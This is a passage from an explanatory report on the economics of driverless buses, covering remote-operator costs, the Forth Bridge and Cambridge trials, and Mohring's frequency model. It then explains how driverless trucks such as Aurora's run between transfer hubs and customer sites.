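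Giving one operator more buses to watch brings diminishing returns. Going from one bus to five saves £20 an hour per bus, but going from five to ten saves only another £2.50. Small fleets save less because an operator cannot watch more buses than are on the road. With one operator watching three buses, the saving would be about £3 an hour per bus. If one bus went in for repair, the other two would each lose about £1.10 an hour. A town with a few driverless buses would therefore have to share a control centre with other towns.

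Putting an attendant on every bus would cancel the saving. After paying for equipment, the operator has £11.40 an hour left from the driver's cost, and an attendant would cost more than that even at Britain's adult minimum wage. The operator couldn't make up the difference however many buses each remote operator handled. This is why Leunig, who would keep a conductor on board, expects no direct saving. Attendants who moved between buses would be cheaper. One attendant at £15 an hour for every three buses would cost £5 per bus-hour and leave a saving of £1.40.

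Automating most of a route saves very little for a similar reason. If a bus needs a human driver for one mile in ten, the operator still has to pay someone to ride the other nine or to wait where they take over. Rebel Group concludes that partial automation is likely to raise costs, and that full automation pays off over the life of a vehicle only if the safety driver leaves within three years.

### Published estimates

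Tirachini and Antoniou's estimates for Munich show how the saving varies with vehicle size. The figures below assume that the operator saves the whole cost of the driver and pays nothing for remote operators, so they are upper limits.

| Vehicle and places | With a driver, per hour | Driverless, per hour | Reduction | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 | €18.90 | €4.40 | 77% | €3.78 to €0.88 |
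| Minibus, 44 | €28.70 | €16.20 | 44% | €0.65 to €0.37 |
| Standard bus, 70 | €36.30 | €23.80 | 34% | €0.52 to €0.34 |
| Articulated bus, 110 | €45.10 | €33.90 | 25% | €0.41 to €0.31 |

Removing the driver cuts the cost of a taxi by far more than that of a bus, because a taxi spreads the driver's pay over so few passengers. A place in a taxi costs about seven times as much as a place on a standard bus when both have drivers, but only 2.6 times as much when neither does. The bus is still cheaper if it fills, but its advantage is smaller, which weakens the cost argument for automating buses first.

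Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, which compares the full costs of cars, taxis and public transport in Switzerland. They estimated that automation would cut the cost of a taxi trip in Zurich by 85%, as Tirachini and Antoniou report. In their analysis, public transport in its present form stays competitive only where many people travel the same way at once. In dense cities, public transport would still cost less than driverless taxis, even shared ones, but elsewhere shared vehicles would cost less. Bösch and colleagues also expected buses to become smaller and more frequent. Ng and Mahmassani (2025), in *Autonomous Minibus Service with Semi-on-demand Routes in Grid Networks*, cite Bösch and colleagues' threshold of 21 passengers for distinguishing a minibus from a bus.

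Most operators would keep some of the driver's cost in another form. In a 2017 British study, Wadud assumed that 40% of the driver's cost would remain for automated taxis, to pay for back-office staff and security equipment. Applying the same assumption to a standard Munich bus gives a saving of about €6.40 an hour, or 18%. If half the driver's cost remains, the saving is 13%. Rebel Group estimates a higher saving of 25 to 33% for full automation. Hochbahn, which runs buses in Hamburg, also expects significant savings from automating scheduled services, but only in the long term.

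Tirachini and Antoniou also estimated how cheaper operation would change fares and subsidies. They model buses whose size and frequency minimise the operator's costs plus the value of passengers' time, so part of any saving goes into more frequent service. They then set the fare that maximises the combined benefit to passengers and operator, and a subsidy covers the rest of the operator's costs. If the operator saves the driver's whole cost and the buses run as fast as before, the best fare in Munich falls to between 69 and 85% of its level with drivers, depending on demand, and the subsidy per trip falls to 45%. If the operator saves only half the driver's cost, the fare falls only to between 91 and 99%, but the subsidy still falls to 79%.

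Running slowly can cancel the savings from removing the driver. A bus that takes twice as long to complete its route carries half as many passengers per hour, so the operator needs twice as many vehicles. On the Munich figures, a driverless standard bus at half speed would cost about €40 to do what a bus with a driver does for €36, even if energy and maintenance costs depended only on distance. In the model, doubling the running time raises the best fare by 21 to 63%, although the operator no longer pays any drivers. Low speed limits like Tampere's therefore affect costs as well as safety, though they matter less on routes where traffic and stops already keep average speeds low, such as those of the Munich buses, which average 18 km/h.

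The saving also depends on local pay. In Santiago, where a driver costs only €6.20 an hour, full automation would cut the cost of a standard bus by 19%, compared with 34% in Munich. If half the driver's cost remained, the Santiago operator would save 5%.

Wages are the only input to all these estimates that operators know with any confidence, though they have some evidence on energy. An engineer at Alexander Dennis, which makes the buses in the main British trials, told the trade magazine routeone that fuel efficiency had improved by at least 7% in off-road tests (Halford (2026), in *Cambridge Connector project paving the way towards autonomy*). That would save about 26 cents an hour in Munich.

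The cost of the self-driving equipment is still an assumption. Tirachini and Antoniou added 25% to the price of a standard bus, based on Wadud's work on cars and trucks, while Bösch and colleagues assumed that automation would add nothing significant. When Tirachini and Antoniou raised their mark-up by half, driverless buses still cost much less than buses with drivers, provided the operator saved the driver's full cost. The savings depend more on how many buses each remote operator oversees, which will also be an assumption until bus operators run fleets without safety drivers and publish their staffing.

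### Wolmar's objection, and the reply from shortages and night service

Wolmar thinks driverless buses will never have a business case. He says sensors and a team to oversee the service would cost more than the driver, and passengers would lose somebody who answers questions, collects fares, deters bad behaviour and notices when an old person needs longer to get off. He has told MPs that training people to drive a bus isn't difficult and doesn't take long, so he sees no problem for the technology to solve.

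His claim about cost is too strong. On his own figure for the driver, the bus company saves money once each remote operator watches three buses, unless the equipment costs much more than £25,000 a year. His concern for passengers is harder to answer, because the obvious remedy is an attendant. Halford reports that the Transport Research Laboratory, a British research company, counted 56 jobs that bus drivers do besides driving, and judged 15 of them difficult and six impossible without staff on board. In the UK Parliament transcript of Wolmar's evidence, the committee's chair suggested that the bus company Stagecoach would consider an employee who looks after passengers better value than one who has to watch the road. That may be true, but the benefit would then be better service at the same cost.

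Jim Hutchinson, chief executive of Fusion Processing, which supplies the driving system in Cambridge, told Halford that driverless buses would also make possible services that driver shortages now prevent. A shortage means that w in the formula is too low. An agency that cannot hire at £17 an hour has to pay more or cancel buses, and both make replacing the driver more worthwhile. One remote operator for five buses is also easier to recruit than five drivers. But Wolmar's point about training applies here, since better pay might fill the vacancies sooner than a technology that still needs safety drivers.

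Removing the driver saves a larger share of the cost at night, because an agency that already owns a bus for daytime use pays little extra for the vehicle when it runs later. In Munich an additional hour with a driver would cost €22.50 for the driver, energy and maintenance. Without a driver it would cost €7.20 plus a share of the cost of a remote operator, or about €12 if that share came to €5. That is a saving of 46%, compared with 21% for an average hour that includes the cost of the vehicle and the same share of a remote operator. Running the bus for longer also lowers the hourly cost of the equipment. At £25,000 a year, the equipment costs £5.70 an hour for a bus that runs 12 hours a day and £3.80 for one that runs 18.

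Walker points to Vancouver, whose trains have run without drivers since 1985 and still come every few minutes late at night. Trains on their own tracks are much easier to automate than buses, but Vancouver shows that a transit company will run late at night when doing so is cheap. A bus company would face two difficulties that the Munich calculation doesn't include. Fewer buses run at night, so each remote operator would have fewer to watch unless the control centre served a wide area. Passengers may also be least willing to ride without staff then.

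### The Forth Bridge trial

Britain's longest test of a full-size automated bus did not directly show what removing the driver would save, because every bus had two employees on board. Stagecoach's *Ferrytoll to Edinburgh Park with AB1* dates the service from May 2023 to 14 February 2025. Five single-deck buses ran 14 miles from a park-and-ride site in Fife, across the Forth Road Bridge, to a train and tram interchange on the edge of Edinburgh. They drove themselves at up to 50 mph on the bridge and the motorways, and a human drove at either end. A safety driver stayed at the wheel throughout, while a "bus captain" helped passengers and dealt with tickets. The BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped* gives an estimated cost of £6.1 million, more than two-thirds of it from the British government. That is about £1.2 million per bus, but it includes developing the system, so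 it is a poor guide to what a fleet would pay for the equipment.

Few people rode the buses, and when the partners announced the end of the service, they said that passenger numbers "did not meet expectations". The BBC's figure of 10,000 passengers a week is an estimate of capacity, and it looks high. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reports ten services a day. At 36 places per bus, that would be about 2,500 places a week, or 5,000 if ten ran in each direction.

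The route explains much of this, and a bus with an ordinary driver would probably have run half empty on it too. Stagecoach told The Courier that it had chosen the route before the pandemic to serve a busy business park, where fewer people now commute. It also said it had always planned to stop when the project's funding ended. Greig Mackay of the passenger charity Bus Users UK pointed out that people from Fife had to take one bus to reach the service and change again for central Edinburgh, while other buses went there directly.

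Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, in *How autonomous bus trials affect passengers’ views*, surveyed 490 riders during the first two months. Some 83% had come to try the technology, and fewer than 6% were commuting. About 95% were satisfied with the trip, although a quarter found the braking too abrupt. Only 38% said they would have felt comfortable with no staff on board. This is a serious problem for any business case that depends on removing all staff, especially since most of these riders were keen enough to seek out an automated bus. Some might change their minds after riding an unstaffed bus, but this trial had none.

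TransportXtra reports that Stagecoach then withdrew from all its autonomous vehicle projects, including the one in Cambridge, to concentrate on its ordinary bus services. Research in Scotland has continued without it. Edinburgh Napier University describes a follow-on project that compares automated and manually driven buses and tests a "Remote Agent" who assists passengers from elsewhere. The project could supply some of the missing evidence on whether remote staff can replace an attendant.

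### The Cambridge Connector

The Cambridge trial, called Connector, is meant to test the business case more directly. The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a local public body, leads it, and Whippet, a small operator, runs the buses. Dan Clarke, the partnership's head of technology, told Halford that it wants to know whether the buses can run entirely by themselves, whether the finances work, and whether all passengers can use them. The finances matter to local government because the area is moving to franchising, where a public authority decides which bus services to buy. Clarke hopes that automation could support overnight or extended services that would otherwise lose too much money.

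*Pod trial looks at feasibility of driverless buses in Cambridge* (McDonnell, 2017) described a £250,000 project that aimed to run ten-seat driverless buses on Cambridge's guided busway after 8 p.m. In 2026 the Connector buses still had safety drivers.

The first Connector route opened in June 2025 with a 15-seat vehicle, and two full-size single-deckers began running on a second route that December. By March 2026 the two routes had carried just over 2,000 passengers, or roughly 50 a week. These figures don't measure demand, because the services were free and the partners had kept them away from commercial routes. The buses were also unreliable at first. BusAndTrainUser went to ride the second route just before Christmas, found the bus running in manual mode, and then waited a couple of months for the system to become more reliable. On such days, a driverless service would need spare drivers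 or would have to cancel buses.

Safety drivers take over for about 10% of the second route, mostly because of the law. On a few tight corners, a bus has to cross the centre line or hang over the kerb. Human drivers do this routinely, but Hutchinson says it is unclear how much leeway the law would give an automated bus. Until the partners settle that with regulators, or choose a route without such corners, they have to pay a driver for the whole trip.

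Hutchinson expects his system to manage most city routes without a safety driver on board by the end of 2027, and the government plans to have the necessary regulations in place by then. He expects some services to have no staff on board and others to have an employee who looks after passengers. Only the unstaffed services would save much on wages. Clarke told Moving People, a transport newsletter, that the next stage would last two years from September 2026 and focus on how to run the buses commercially. In May the partners were still waiting to hear whether the government would pay for that stage.

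## How lower costs could make buses more frequent

A passenger who just misses a half-hourly bus waits 30 minutes for the next one, and a passenger who has to change buses runs that risk twice. People mind waiting more than riding. *The Mohring Effect* (Silva, 2019), a review of the economics of bus frequency, reports that commuters typically value travel time at about half their hourly wage, and time spent waiting or walking to a stop at two or three times that rate. Cutting the average wait by five minutes is therefore worth as much to them as cutting the ride by 10 to 15 minutes.

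### The best frequency for one route

Running more buses costs the agency money but saves passengers time. Economists look for the frequency that minimises the sum of the two costs:

C(f) = c·T·f + v·D/(2f)

Here f is the number of buses per hour, c is the cost of a bus-hour, T is the time in hours that a bus takes to complete its round trip, D is the number of passengers per hour, and v is the value they put on an hour of waiting. A route with f departures an hour needs T·f buses on the road, so the first term is the operator's hourly cost. If buses come at even intervals and passengers turn up at random, the average wait is half the headway, or 1/(2f) hours, and the second term is the value of everyone's waiting. The sum is lowest when one more bus an hour would cost exactly as much as the waiting it saves. That happens when cT = vD/(2f²), which gives

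f* = √(vD/(2cT))

The best frequency therefore rises with the square root of ridership and falls with the square root of cost. Mohring derived this rule in a 1971 discussion paper, *Optimization and Scale Economies in Urban Bus Transportation*, which became a well-known journal article in 1972.

Suppose a bus route carries 120 passengers an hour, a round trip takes an hour, and each bus costs $150 an hour to run. Passengers would pay $30 to avoid an hour of waiting. Suppose also that removing the driver cuts the cost of running each bus to $90 an hour.

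| | Buses per hour | Average wait | Operator's cost per hour | Value of waiting per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drivers, best frequency | 3.5 | 8.7 min | $520 | $520 | $1,039 |
| Driverless, old timetable | 3.5 | 8.7 min | $312 | $520 | $831 |
| Driverless, best frequency | 4.5 | 6.7 min | $402 | $402 | $805 |
| Driverless, old budget | 5.8 | 5.2 min | $520 | $312 | $831 |

The old budget would pay for 5.8 buses an hour, but the best frequency is 4.5. Each extra bus saves less waiting than the one before, and beyond 4.5 an hour, another bus costs $90 but saves less than $90 worth of passengers' time.

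Spending the whole saving on extra buses produces the same total gain, on this measure, as keeping the old timetable and returning the money to taxpayers. The extra buses save passengers time worth $208 an hour, which equals the cash the treasury would gain under the old timetable. The two policies are equal for a saving of any size, provided that the old frequency was the best one. Advocates who assume that savings will be spent on more service therefore can't rely on this model alone to show that the money should be spent that way.

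The paper *Setting Frequencies on Bus Routes* starts from the fact that politicians usually fix the subsidy, and planners then divide the available buses among routes and times of day. If the budget stayed the same, planners would run 5.8 buses an hour on this route, or move some of the money to a route that needs it more. Politicians who wanted to cut the subsidy would keep the service at 3.5. An agency would run 4.5 only if somebody weighed public money against passengers' time, which doesn't appear in its accounts.

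The assumed saving of 40% is also generous, because it leaves nothing to pay for remote operators or driving equipment. If the cost of a bus-hour fell by only 20%, to $120, the best frequency would be 3.9 buses an hour and the old budget would buy 4.3. At the best frequency, the average wait would fall by less than a minute.

### The Mohring effect

The formula holds ridership fixed, but better service attracts riders. Mohring described the reverse process: "fewer riders lead to less frequent service leads to fewer riders".

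If ridership on the example route doubled to 240 passengers an hour, the formula's best frequency with drivers would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 buses an hour. At that frequency, the average wait would fall from 8.7 to 6.1 minutes, saving the original 120 passengers about two and a half minutes each. This gain to existing passengers from higher ridership is the Mohring effect. Mohring pointed out that when ridership doubles, the best frequency rises slightly more than the square-root rule implies, because each bus in a more frequent service makes fewer stops and finishes its round trip sooner.

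New riders don't consider this benefit to others when deciding whether to travel, so economists use it to justify subsidised fares. In Mohring's illustration for Minneapolis and St Paul, the benefit came to about a third of the 30-cent fare. The effect is strongest where buses are infrequent. At 30 buses an hour the average wait is already one minute, so more riders can hardly shorten it. Silva reports that Parry and Small estimated in 2009 that the best subsidy for off-peak buses in Washington, Los Angeles and London was more than 90% of operating costs. The Mohring effect accounted for 55 to 61% of that subsidy, but only 15% of the subsidy at peak times in London.

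Cheaper buses could therefore start a cycle in which more frequent service attracts riders and more riders justify more frequent service, though the effect is probably weak. If the increase from 3.5 to 4.5 buses an hour attracted 10% more riders, the best frequency would rise again to 4.7, which would take another 20 seconds off the average wait. *Network design for line-based autonomous bus services* (Hatzenbühler, Cats and Jenelius, 2022) models driverless buses in a Swedish urban area and predicts that most of the extra passengers would otherwise have walked. They would benefit from the service, but few cars would come off the road.

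### Why driverless buses could be smaller

An operator that pays a driver for every bus has a reason to use large buses. Smaller buses can provide the same number of places at a higher frequency, but each place costs more, as Oldfield and Bly (1988) explain in *An analytic investigation of optimal bus size*. Removing the driver makes that extra cost much smaller.

Jansson (1980) extended Mohring's model to choose frequency and bus size together, according to *Analytical modeling of a stop-less modular bus line* (Zhao, Nassir and Fielbaum, 2025). In the extended model, a bus-hour costs c₀ + c₁K, where K is the number of places on the bus, c₀ is the part that is the same for a bus of any size, including the driver, and c₁ is the cost of each additional place. The operator needs a certain number of places per hour to carry everyone, and the c₁ part of the cost is the same whether a few large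 buses or many small ones provide them, so only c₀ makes frequent service more expensive. If boarding takes no time, the earlier formula gives the best frequency, with c₀ in place of c.

This makes automation look far more powerful. If it reduces c₀ to a fraction α of its old value, the best frequency rises by a factor of 1/√α and the best vehicle size shrinks by √α. Tirachini gives these values in a set of slides:

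| City | α | Frequency multiplied by | Vehicle size multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Berlin | 0.19 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Santiago | 0.32 | 1.8 | 0.57 |

In Munich, a route with a 70-place bus every 15 minutes would instead have a 28-place bus every six minutes. But these figures assume that the bus company saves the driver's whole cost and pays no remote operators. The slides' cost figures imply that c₀ falls from about €18 an hour to €3. If a share of a remote operator's time added €5 per vehicle-hour, c₀ would be €8, and the best service would be a bus with about 47 places every 10 minutes. Remote supervision costs the same for a small bus as for a large one, so it restores some of the advantage of large buses.

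Other models also show buses becoming more frequent, but by different amounts. *Transitioning towards the deployment of line-based autonomous buses* (Hatzenbühler, Cats and Jenelius, 2020) studied Kista, a district of Stockholm, where frequency increased and vehicle size fell only marginally, according to the summary in Hatzenbuhler (2020). *Optimization of service frequency and vehicle size for automated bus systems* (Sadrani, Tirachini and Antoniou, 2022) added the discomfort of crowding and the chance that a full bus leaves people behind. On corridors in Regensburg, Germany, and in Santiago, crowding raised the best frequency more for automated buses than for buses with drivers, so the automated buses ran emptier. On a crowded route, passengers could gain a lot even in a city where drivers' wages are low.

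Part of this gain doesn't depend on automation. *Optimizing bus-size and headway in transit networks* (2012) reports that researchers had concluded by the 1990s that running smaller buses more often was more efficient, even with a driver on every bus. A study that compares today's large buses with small driverless ones may therefore attribute to automation improvements that an agency could already have made.

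### The Munich and Chicago simulations

*Semi-on-Demand Off-Peak Transit Services with Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Ng, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to ten bus routes in eastern Munich. For peak hours, it finds the vehicle size and time between buses that minimise waiting and operating costs while carrying every passenger within the existing budget. It takes its vehicle costs from Tirachini and Antoniou and assumes that removing the driver saves the full €15.30 an hour. The time between buses at peak falls from 5–20 minutes to 1–5.5 minutes, and vehicles with 5 to 44 places replace the 70-place buses.

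| Route | Passengers per peak hour | Present service | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 622 | 15 buses, every 6 min | 32 vehicles with 44 places, every 3 min |
| 2 | 114 | 2 buses, every 20 min | 12 vehicles with 8 places, every 3.5 min |
| 3 | 498 | 14 buses, every 5 min | 80 vehicles with 8 places, every minute |
| 10 | 188 | 2 buses, every 15 min | 4 vehicles with 20 places, every 5.5 min |

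Across all ten routes, 318 vehicles would replace 68, so the results are very sensitive to any per-vehicle cost. On route 3, the 80 small vehicles would cost €472 an hour, slightly less than the €508 that the 14 buses cost now. Adding €5 per vehicle-hour for remote operators would raise that to €872, far over the budget, and the agency would have to choose larger vehicles and run them less often.

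Ng and colleagues also tested a transition in which the agency keeps all its drivers and adds driverless vehicles alongside them. Headways still fell, to between 2.5 and 10 minutes. The money came from the lower running costs of smaller vehicles. The researchers left out the cost of buying these vehicles because they assumed the agency had already committed to a full driverless fleet. The transition would be much less affordable for an agency that hadn't.

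The study's "semi-on-demand" service is for quiet hours, when the larger fleet would have vehicles to spare. Each vehicle serves ordinary stops on the inner part of its route, then picks people up and drops them off at their doors on the outer part. The study simulated evenings from 9 p.m. to midnight, with 100 randomly generated sets of trips for each scenario. Compared with driverless vehicles on fixed routes, the best mix of fixed and flexible service cut the combined cost of passengers' time and operation by 15 to 50%, depending on the route. It worked best where few people boarded each vehicle at the terminus. On route 1, the busiest, up to 65 requests went unserved once the flexible part exceeded 6 kilometres.

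Ridership in the simulation depended on how far people had to walk but not on how often the vehicles came, so the results leave out the Mohring effect. This may make the benefits look smaller than they are, but the simulation also leaves out the cost of remote operators, which makes them look larger.

In their separate study of minibuses on grid networks, Ng and Mahmassani kept headways constant and looked only at door-to-door pick-up. They simulated two Chicago routes at off-peak times, using the same number of driverless minibuses for the fixed and flexible services, so saved wages don't affect the comparison.

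| | Route 126 | Route 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers per hour | 80 | 50 |
| Headway | 15 min | 20 min |
| Average wait, fixed and flexible | 7.5 and 8.6 min | 10.0 and 11.2 min |
| Average ride, fixed and flexible | 22.1 and 19.2 min | 10.5 and 17.0 min |
| Net gain per passenger | $2.50 | $1.90 |

Passengers waited about a minute longer on both routes but no longer had to walk to a stop, and a minute of walking counts in the model as two minutes of riding. Rides on route 126 became shorter because the ordinary bus has about five stops per kilometre. On route 84 the minibuses made long detours, and in some simulated hours the flexible service did worse than the fixed one. Vehicles with 15 to 30 places gave the best results. The flexible service lost its advantage above roughly 120 passengers an hour on route 126 and 65 on route 84, because each extra pick-up delays the people already on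 board.

An agency could therefore use its savings to shorten walks to the stop instead of waits, at least on quiet routes. People who find walking difficult would gain most. Those who live beside a stop would only wait longer and perhaps have a slower ride.

### Evidence from driverless metros

Simulations can't show what transit agencies will do with the money they save. Driverless buses are too new to provide evidence, but some metros have run without drivers for decades.

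Two well-known conversions to driverless trains made service more frequent, mostly through better train control. The Paris operator RATP automated Line 1 in 2011 and 2012, and the shortest headway it could run at busy times fell from 105 to 85 seconds. In Nuremberg, automation cut the shortest headway on the section that lines U2 and U3 share from 200 to 100 seconds. Computers can run trains closer together and turn them round faster at the terminus, which would have been useful even if the operators had kept paying every driver. The average passenger on Line 1 also waited only about ten seconds less.

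Automated metros employ fewer people. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) estimates that automation could reduce staff by 30 to 70%. The wage bill may fall by less, because the remaining staff may earn more. Lines equipped for automation also cost more to build.

Purpose-built lines are closer to what bus advocates have in mind. Copenhagen designed its metro, which opened in 2002, around short trains that run often, and it has operated all night since 2009. Vancouver also runs driverless trains every few minutes late in the evening. Both cities run small vehicles frequently even when few people travel, as the formula predicts when an extra departure costs little. However, neither system has an earlier service with drivers for comparison, so some of that frequency may reflect generous funding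 or a policy of attracting riders. London's Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers since 1987 but keeps an attendant on every train, so each extra train still requires another member of staff.

The incentive to run more vehicles should apply to buses as well as trains. It may be stronger for buses, because a bus driver's pay is spread over fewer passengers than a train driver's. But buses won't match the precision that allows trains to run 85 seconds apart, because a parked van or a cyclist can delay any bus on a street.

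### Why waits may fall by less

Such delays make buses bunch. A late bus finds more people at each stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind, while the bus after it has fewer people to collect and catches up. Ng and Mahmassani give the standard formula for the average wait of passengers who arrive at random, H/2 + σ²/(2H), where H is the average headway and σ² is the variance of the headways. With a bus exactly every 10 minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, there are still six buses an hour, but the average wait rises to 8.2 minutes because more people arrive during the long gaps. That is nearly as long as the 8.7 minutes in the worked example before automation, when only 3.5 buses ran each hour.

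Automation might reduce bunching. A control centre could slow a bus that is catching up with the one in front, and software would follow the instruction more consistently than a driver. But the buses would also have to avoid causing delays themselves, such as by stopping suddenly for harmless objects or waiting for a remote operator's permission to overtake.

Cautious driving also makes passengers' rides longer. If it made the round trip in the worked example a quarter longer, the best driverless frequency would fall from 4.5 to 4 buses an hour. The average wait would still be 1.2 minutes shorter than with drivers, but a 15-minute ride would take almost 19 minutes. Passengers would be worse off even if they minded a minute of waiting three times as much as a minute of riding.

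Very short headways can also overload the stops. Suppose a vehicle occupies a single-bay stop for 30 seconds, including pulling in and out. At one vehicle a minute, as on route 3 in the Munich study, the bay is in use half the time, and a vehicle that arrives 30 seconds early may have to queue. If a second route uses the same stop at the same frequency, the bay is always in use. A bus lane wouldn't solve this, because the vehicles would be waiting for one another.

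The formula probably overestimates current waits on infrequent routes. Mohring acknowledged that passengers wait half the headway only under restrictive conditions, such as when the company publishes no timetable or doesn't keep to it. Most people who use a half-hourly bus check the time and reach the stop a few minutes early, so doubling the frequency would hardly change how long they wait there. They would still benefit from being able to travel closer to the time they wanted, but waiting at home is less unpleasant than waiting at a stop.

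Some places may also have too many buses already. *Optimal fares and frequencies for bus services in a small city* (Asplund and Pyddoke, 2020) modelled Uppsala in Sweden, including street congestion and crowding on board, and found large gains from running fewer buses, especially in the outer part of the city. In a place like that, cheaper buses would first raise the best frequency towards the existing one, and only further savings would justify adding more. If the route in the worked example already had 4.5 buses an hour with drivers, removing the drivers would make that the best frequency, and the agency would have no reason to add more.

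## How a truck runs without a driver

Unlike a driverless bus, a driverless truck doesn't have to protect standing passengers or serve bus stops. On a long trip it spends most of its time on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and all the traffic on its side goes the same way. Truck developers have therefore started with motorways. But a loaded truck is heavy, bends in the middle and has few safe places to stop if something fails.

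### One load and two transfer hubs

A transfer hub is a freight yard near a motorway where trailers are switched between human-driven and driverless trucks. Suppose a warehouse in a Dallas suburb is sending a trailer of tinned food to a supermarket depot near Houston, about 240 miles away. A local driver collects the trailer with an ordinary tractor, the front unit that holds the engine and cab, and takes it to a hub on the edge of Dallas. The driver leaves it there and picks up another trailer that has just arrived from Houston.

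Yard staff couple the loaded trailer to an automated tractor. They check the brakes, tyres, lights and coupling, as a truck driver would, then clean the sensors and make sure none has moved. They have to be thorough, because nobody on board will smell a hot brake or hear a tyre coming apart. A dispatcher then releases the truck if the weather and roadworks along the route are within the system's operational design domain.

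The truck follows a short access road and joins the motorway. Merging is one of the harder parts of the trip because a loaded truck gains speed slowly and needs a long gap in traffic. After that it mostly stays in one lane, keeps well back from the vehicle ahead and moves over for anything stopped on the shoulder. Remote operators answer its requests for help, for instance by confirming that cones have closed a lane, but they don't steer. About four hours later the truck leaves the motorway and parks at the Houston hub. Staff inspect it again, and a second local driver takes the trailer to the depot and backs it up to a loading bay.

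Developers who use hubs don't have to automate suburban junctions, gatehouses and loading bays, but the handovers take time. If each of the two handovers takes half an hour, they add an hour to a four-hour drive that one human driver could have made door to door. An extra hour matters far less on a 1,000-mile trip, so hubs suit long routes best.

### Direct runs to customers

A company that sends many loads between the same two sites would rather skip the hubs, which require two local drivers and detours. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company whose trucks carry freight across the southern United States, now prioritizes direct runs. In July, Aurora (2026) told investors that its trucks were already running with nobody behind the wheel between Detmar Logistics' site in Midland, Texas, and a sand mine in Monahans. The two towns are about 50 miles apart, so stopping at hubs would make little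 sense.

Direct runs bring back some of the problems that hubs avoid. In February, Aurora (2026) announced that automated mapping would let it add customers' sites "at scale". But in a freight yard, people walk between parked trailers, forklifts cross without warning, and a guard may wave each truck to a different bay. The customer can make the truck's task easier by reserving a lane and a few parking spaces just inside the gate, where the truck leaves its trailer for yard staff to move. The customer then has a small transfer hub on its own land and no longer needs a local driver on the public road.

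### Stopping a loaded truck

A truck on an American interstate can weigh up to 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) without a special permit, about twenty times as much as a car. Stopping it from the same speed means its brakes must absorb about twenty times as much energy. Trucks have bigger brakes and more wheels, but they still take longer to stop. Federal rules require most new tractors to stop a loaded trailer from 60 mph within 250 feet on a dry road. That is a deceleration of about 4.7 m/s², while many cars can decelerate at 8 m/s² or more.

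At 65 mph a truck covers 29.1 metres a second. The table compares its stopping distance with two sensor ranges, using the same braking formula as for buses and allowing one second for the system to respond. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that Aurora's sensors could detect objects more than 400 yards (366 metres) away when the service launched in 2025. Aurora gives the lidar on its 2026 trucks a range of 1 km, which is more than 34 seconds of travel at 65 mph.

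| Braking | Distance to stop from 65 mph | Time to decide, seeing 366 m | Time to decide, seeing 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 m/s² (hard, dry road) | 119 m | 8.5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 198 m | 5.8 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 1.5 m/s² (gentle) | 310 m | 1.9 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 1 m/s² (packed snow) | 451 m | Too late | 19 seconds |

The longer range mainly gives the truck time to avoid an emergency stop, since the older range was already enough to make one on a dry or wet road. If a car has broken down in the lane ahead, the software can identify it, wait for a gap and change lanes, which may take 20 seconds in steady traffic. Hard braking can shift the cargo, and a driver close behind may not react in time. On a slippery road, it can also make the truck jackknife, which means the trailer pushes the tractor round until the two fold together.

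The 34 seconds that Aurora calls a "superhuman standard for safety" depend on a range of 1 km, which is a best case. If a lidar takes a reading every 0.05 degrees, neighbouring readings are 87 cm apart at 1 km, so at most one or two may land on a pedestrian. At 300 metres they are 26 cm apart, close enough for the software to recognise a shape. Aurora's lidar also measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the truck, so it can pick out a stationary vehicle in moving traffic sooner than a scanner that only measures distance. But hills block every sensor on the truck. American road designers plan for drivers to see about 200 metres ahead at 65 mph, so the extra range may be of no use on a tight bend or over a crest.

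### The trailer and the shoulder

In a turn, a trailer's wheels follow a tighter path than the tractor's. The wheels of a long American trailer can be 12 metres behind the point where it joins the tractor. If that point follows a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the trailer's wheels settle into a circle with a radius of √(20² − 12²), or 16 metres. The software therefore has to plan a path for the tractor that keeps the trailer's wheels off the kerb and away from anyone standing there.

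The trailer also blocks the view directly behind it. Sensors on the tractor can cover the area along both sides, but in a turn the trailer blocks the view on one side. Sensors on the trailer would help, but trucking companies usually own several trailers for each tractor and swap them daily. The developer must also check how the truck handles with each type of trailer. Aurora did this for the trailers that carry Detmar's sand and says it took little extra work.

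A faulty robotaxi can usually pull over on a side street, but a truck on a motorway often has nowhere good to stop. This is the hardest difference to engineer around. A truck is up to 2.6 metres wide and a typical interstate shoulder is about 3 metres, which leaves less than half a metre between a parked truck and traffic passing at 65 mph. Many bridges have no usable shoulder. Continuing to the next exit is often safer, but if the exit is five miles away, the truck's backup systems must steer and brake it for nearly five minutes.

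For this reason developers duplicate the steering, brakes, power supply and computers. Roush, an engineering company, fits the backup systems to Aurora's new trucks. Kodiak AI, Aurora's closest American rival, has secured backup steering for 100 trucks, according to MarketBeat (2025). Ordinary trucks don't come with all of this equipment, so a driverless truck needs either an expensive conversion or a manufacturer willing to install the backups at the factory.

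### Aurora's first fourteen months

Aurora began carrying freight for paying customers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with no safety driver on board. In the previous four years its trucks had delivered more than 10,000 loads over 3 million miles with people supervising them, but had covered only about 1,200 miles without a driver. Before the launch, Aurora finished a safety case and shared it with federal and Texas agencies.

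Transport Topics called this the first commercial driverless freight service in the United States, but that is true only of heavy trucks on public roads. In 2021, Gatik was running smaller box trucks without drivers on short deliveries for Walmart in Arkansas. Kodiak had also delivered two driverless heavy trucks by the start of 2025, though for use off the highway.

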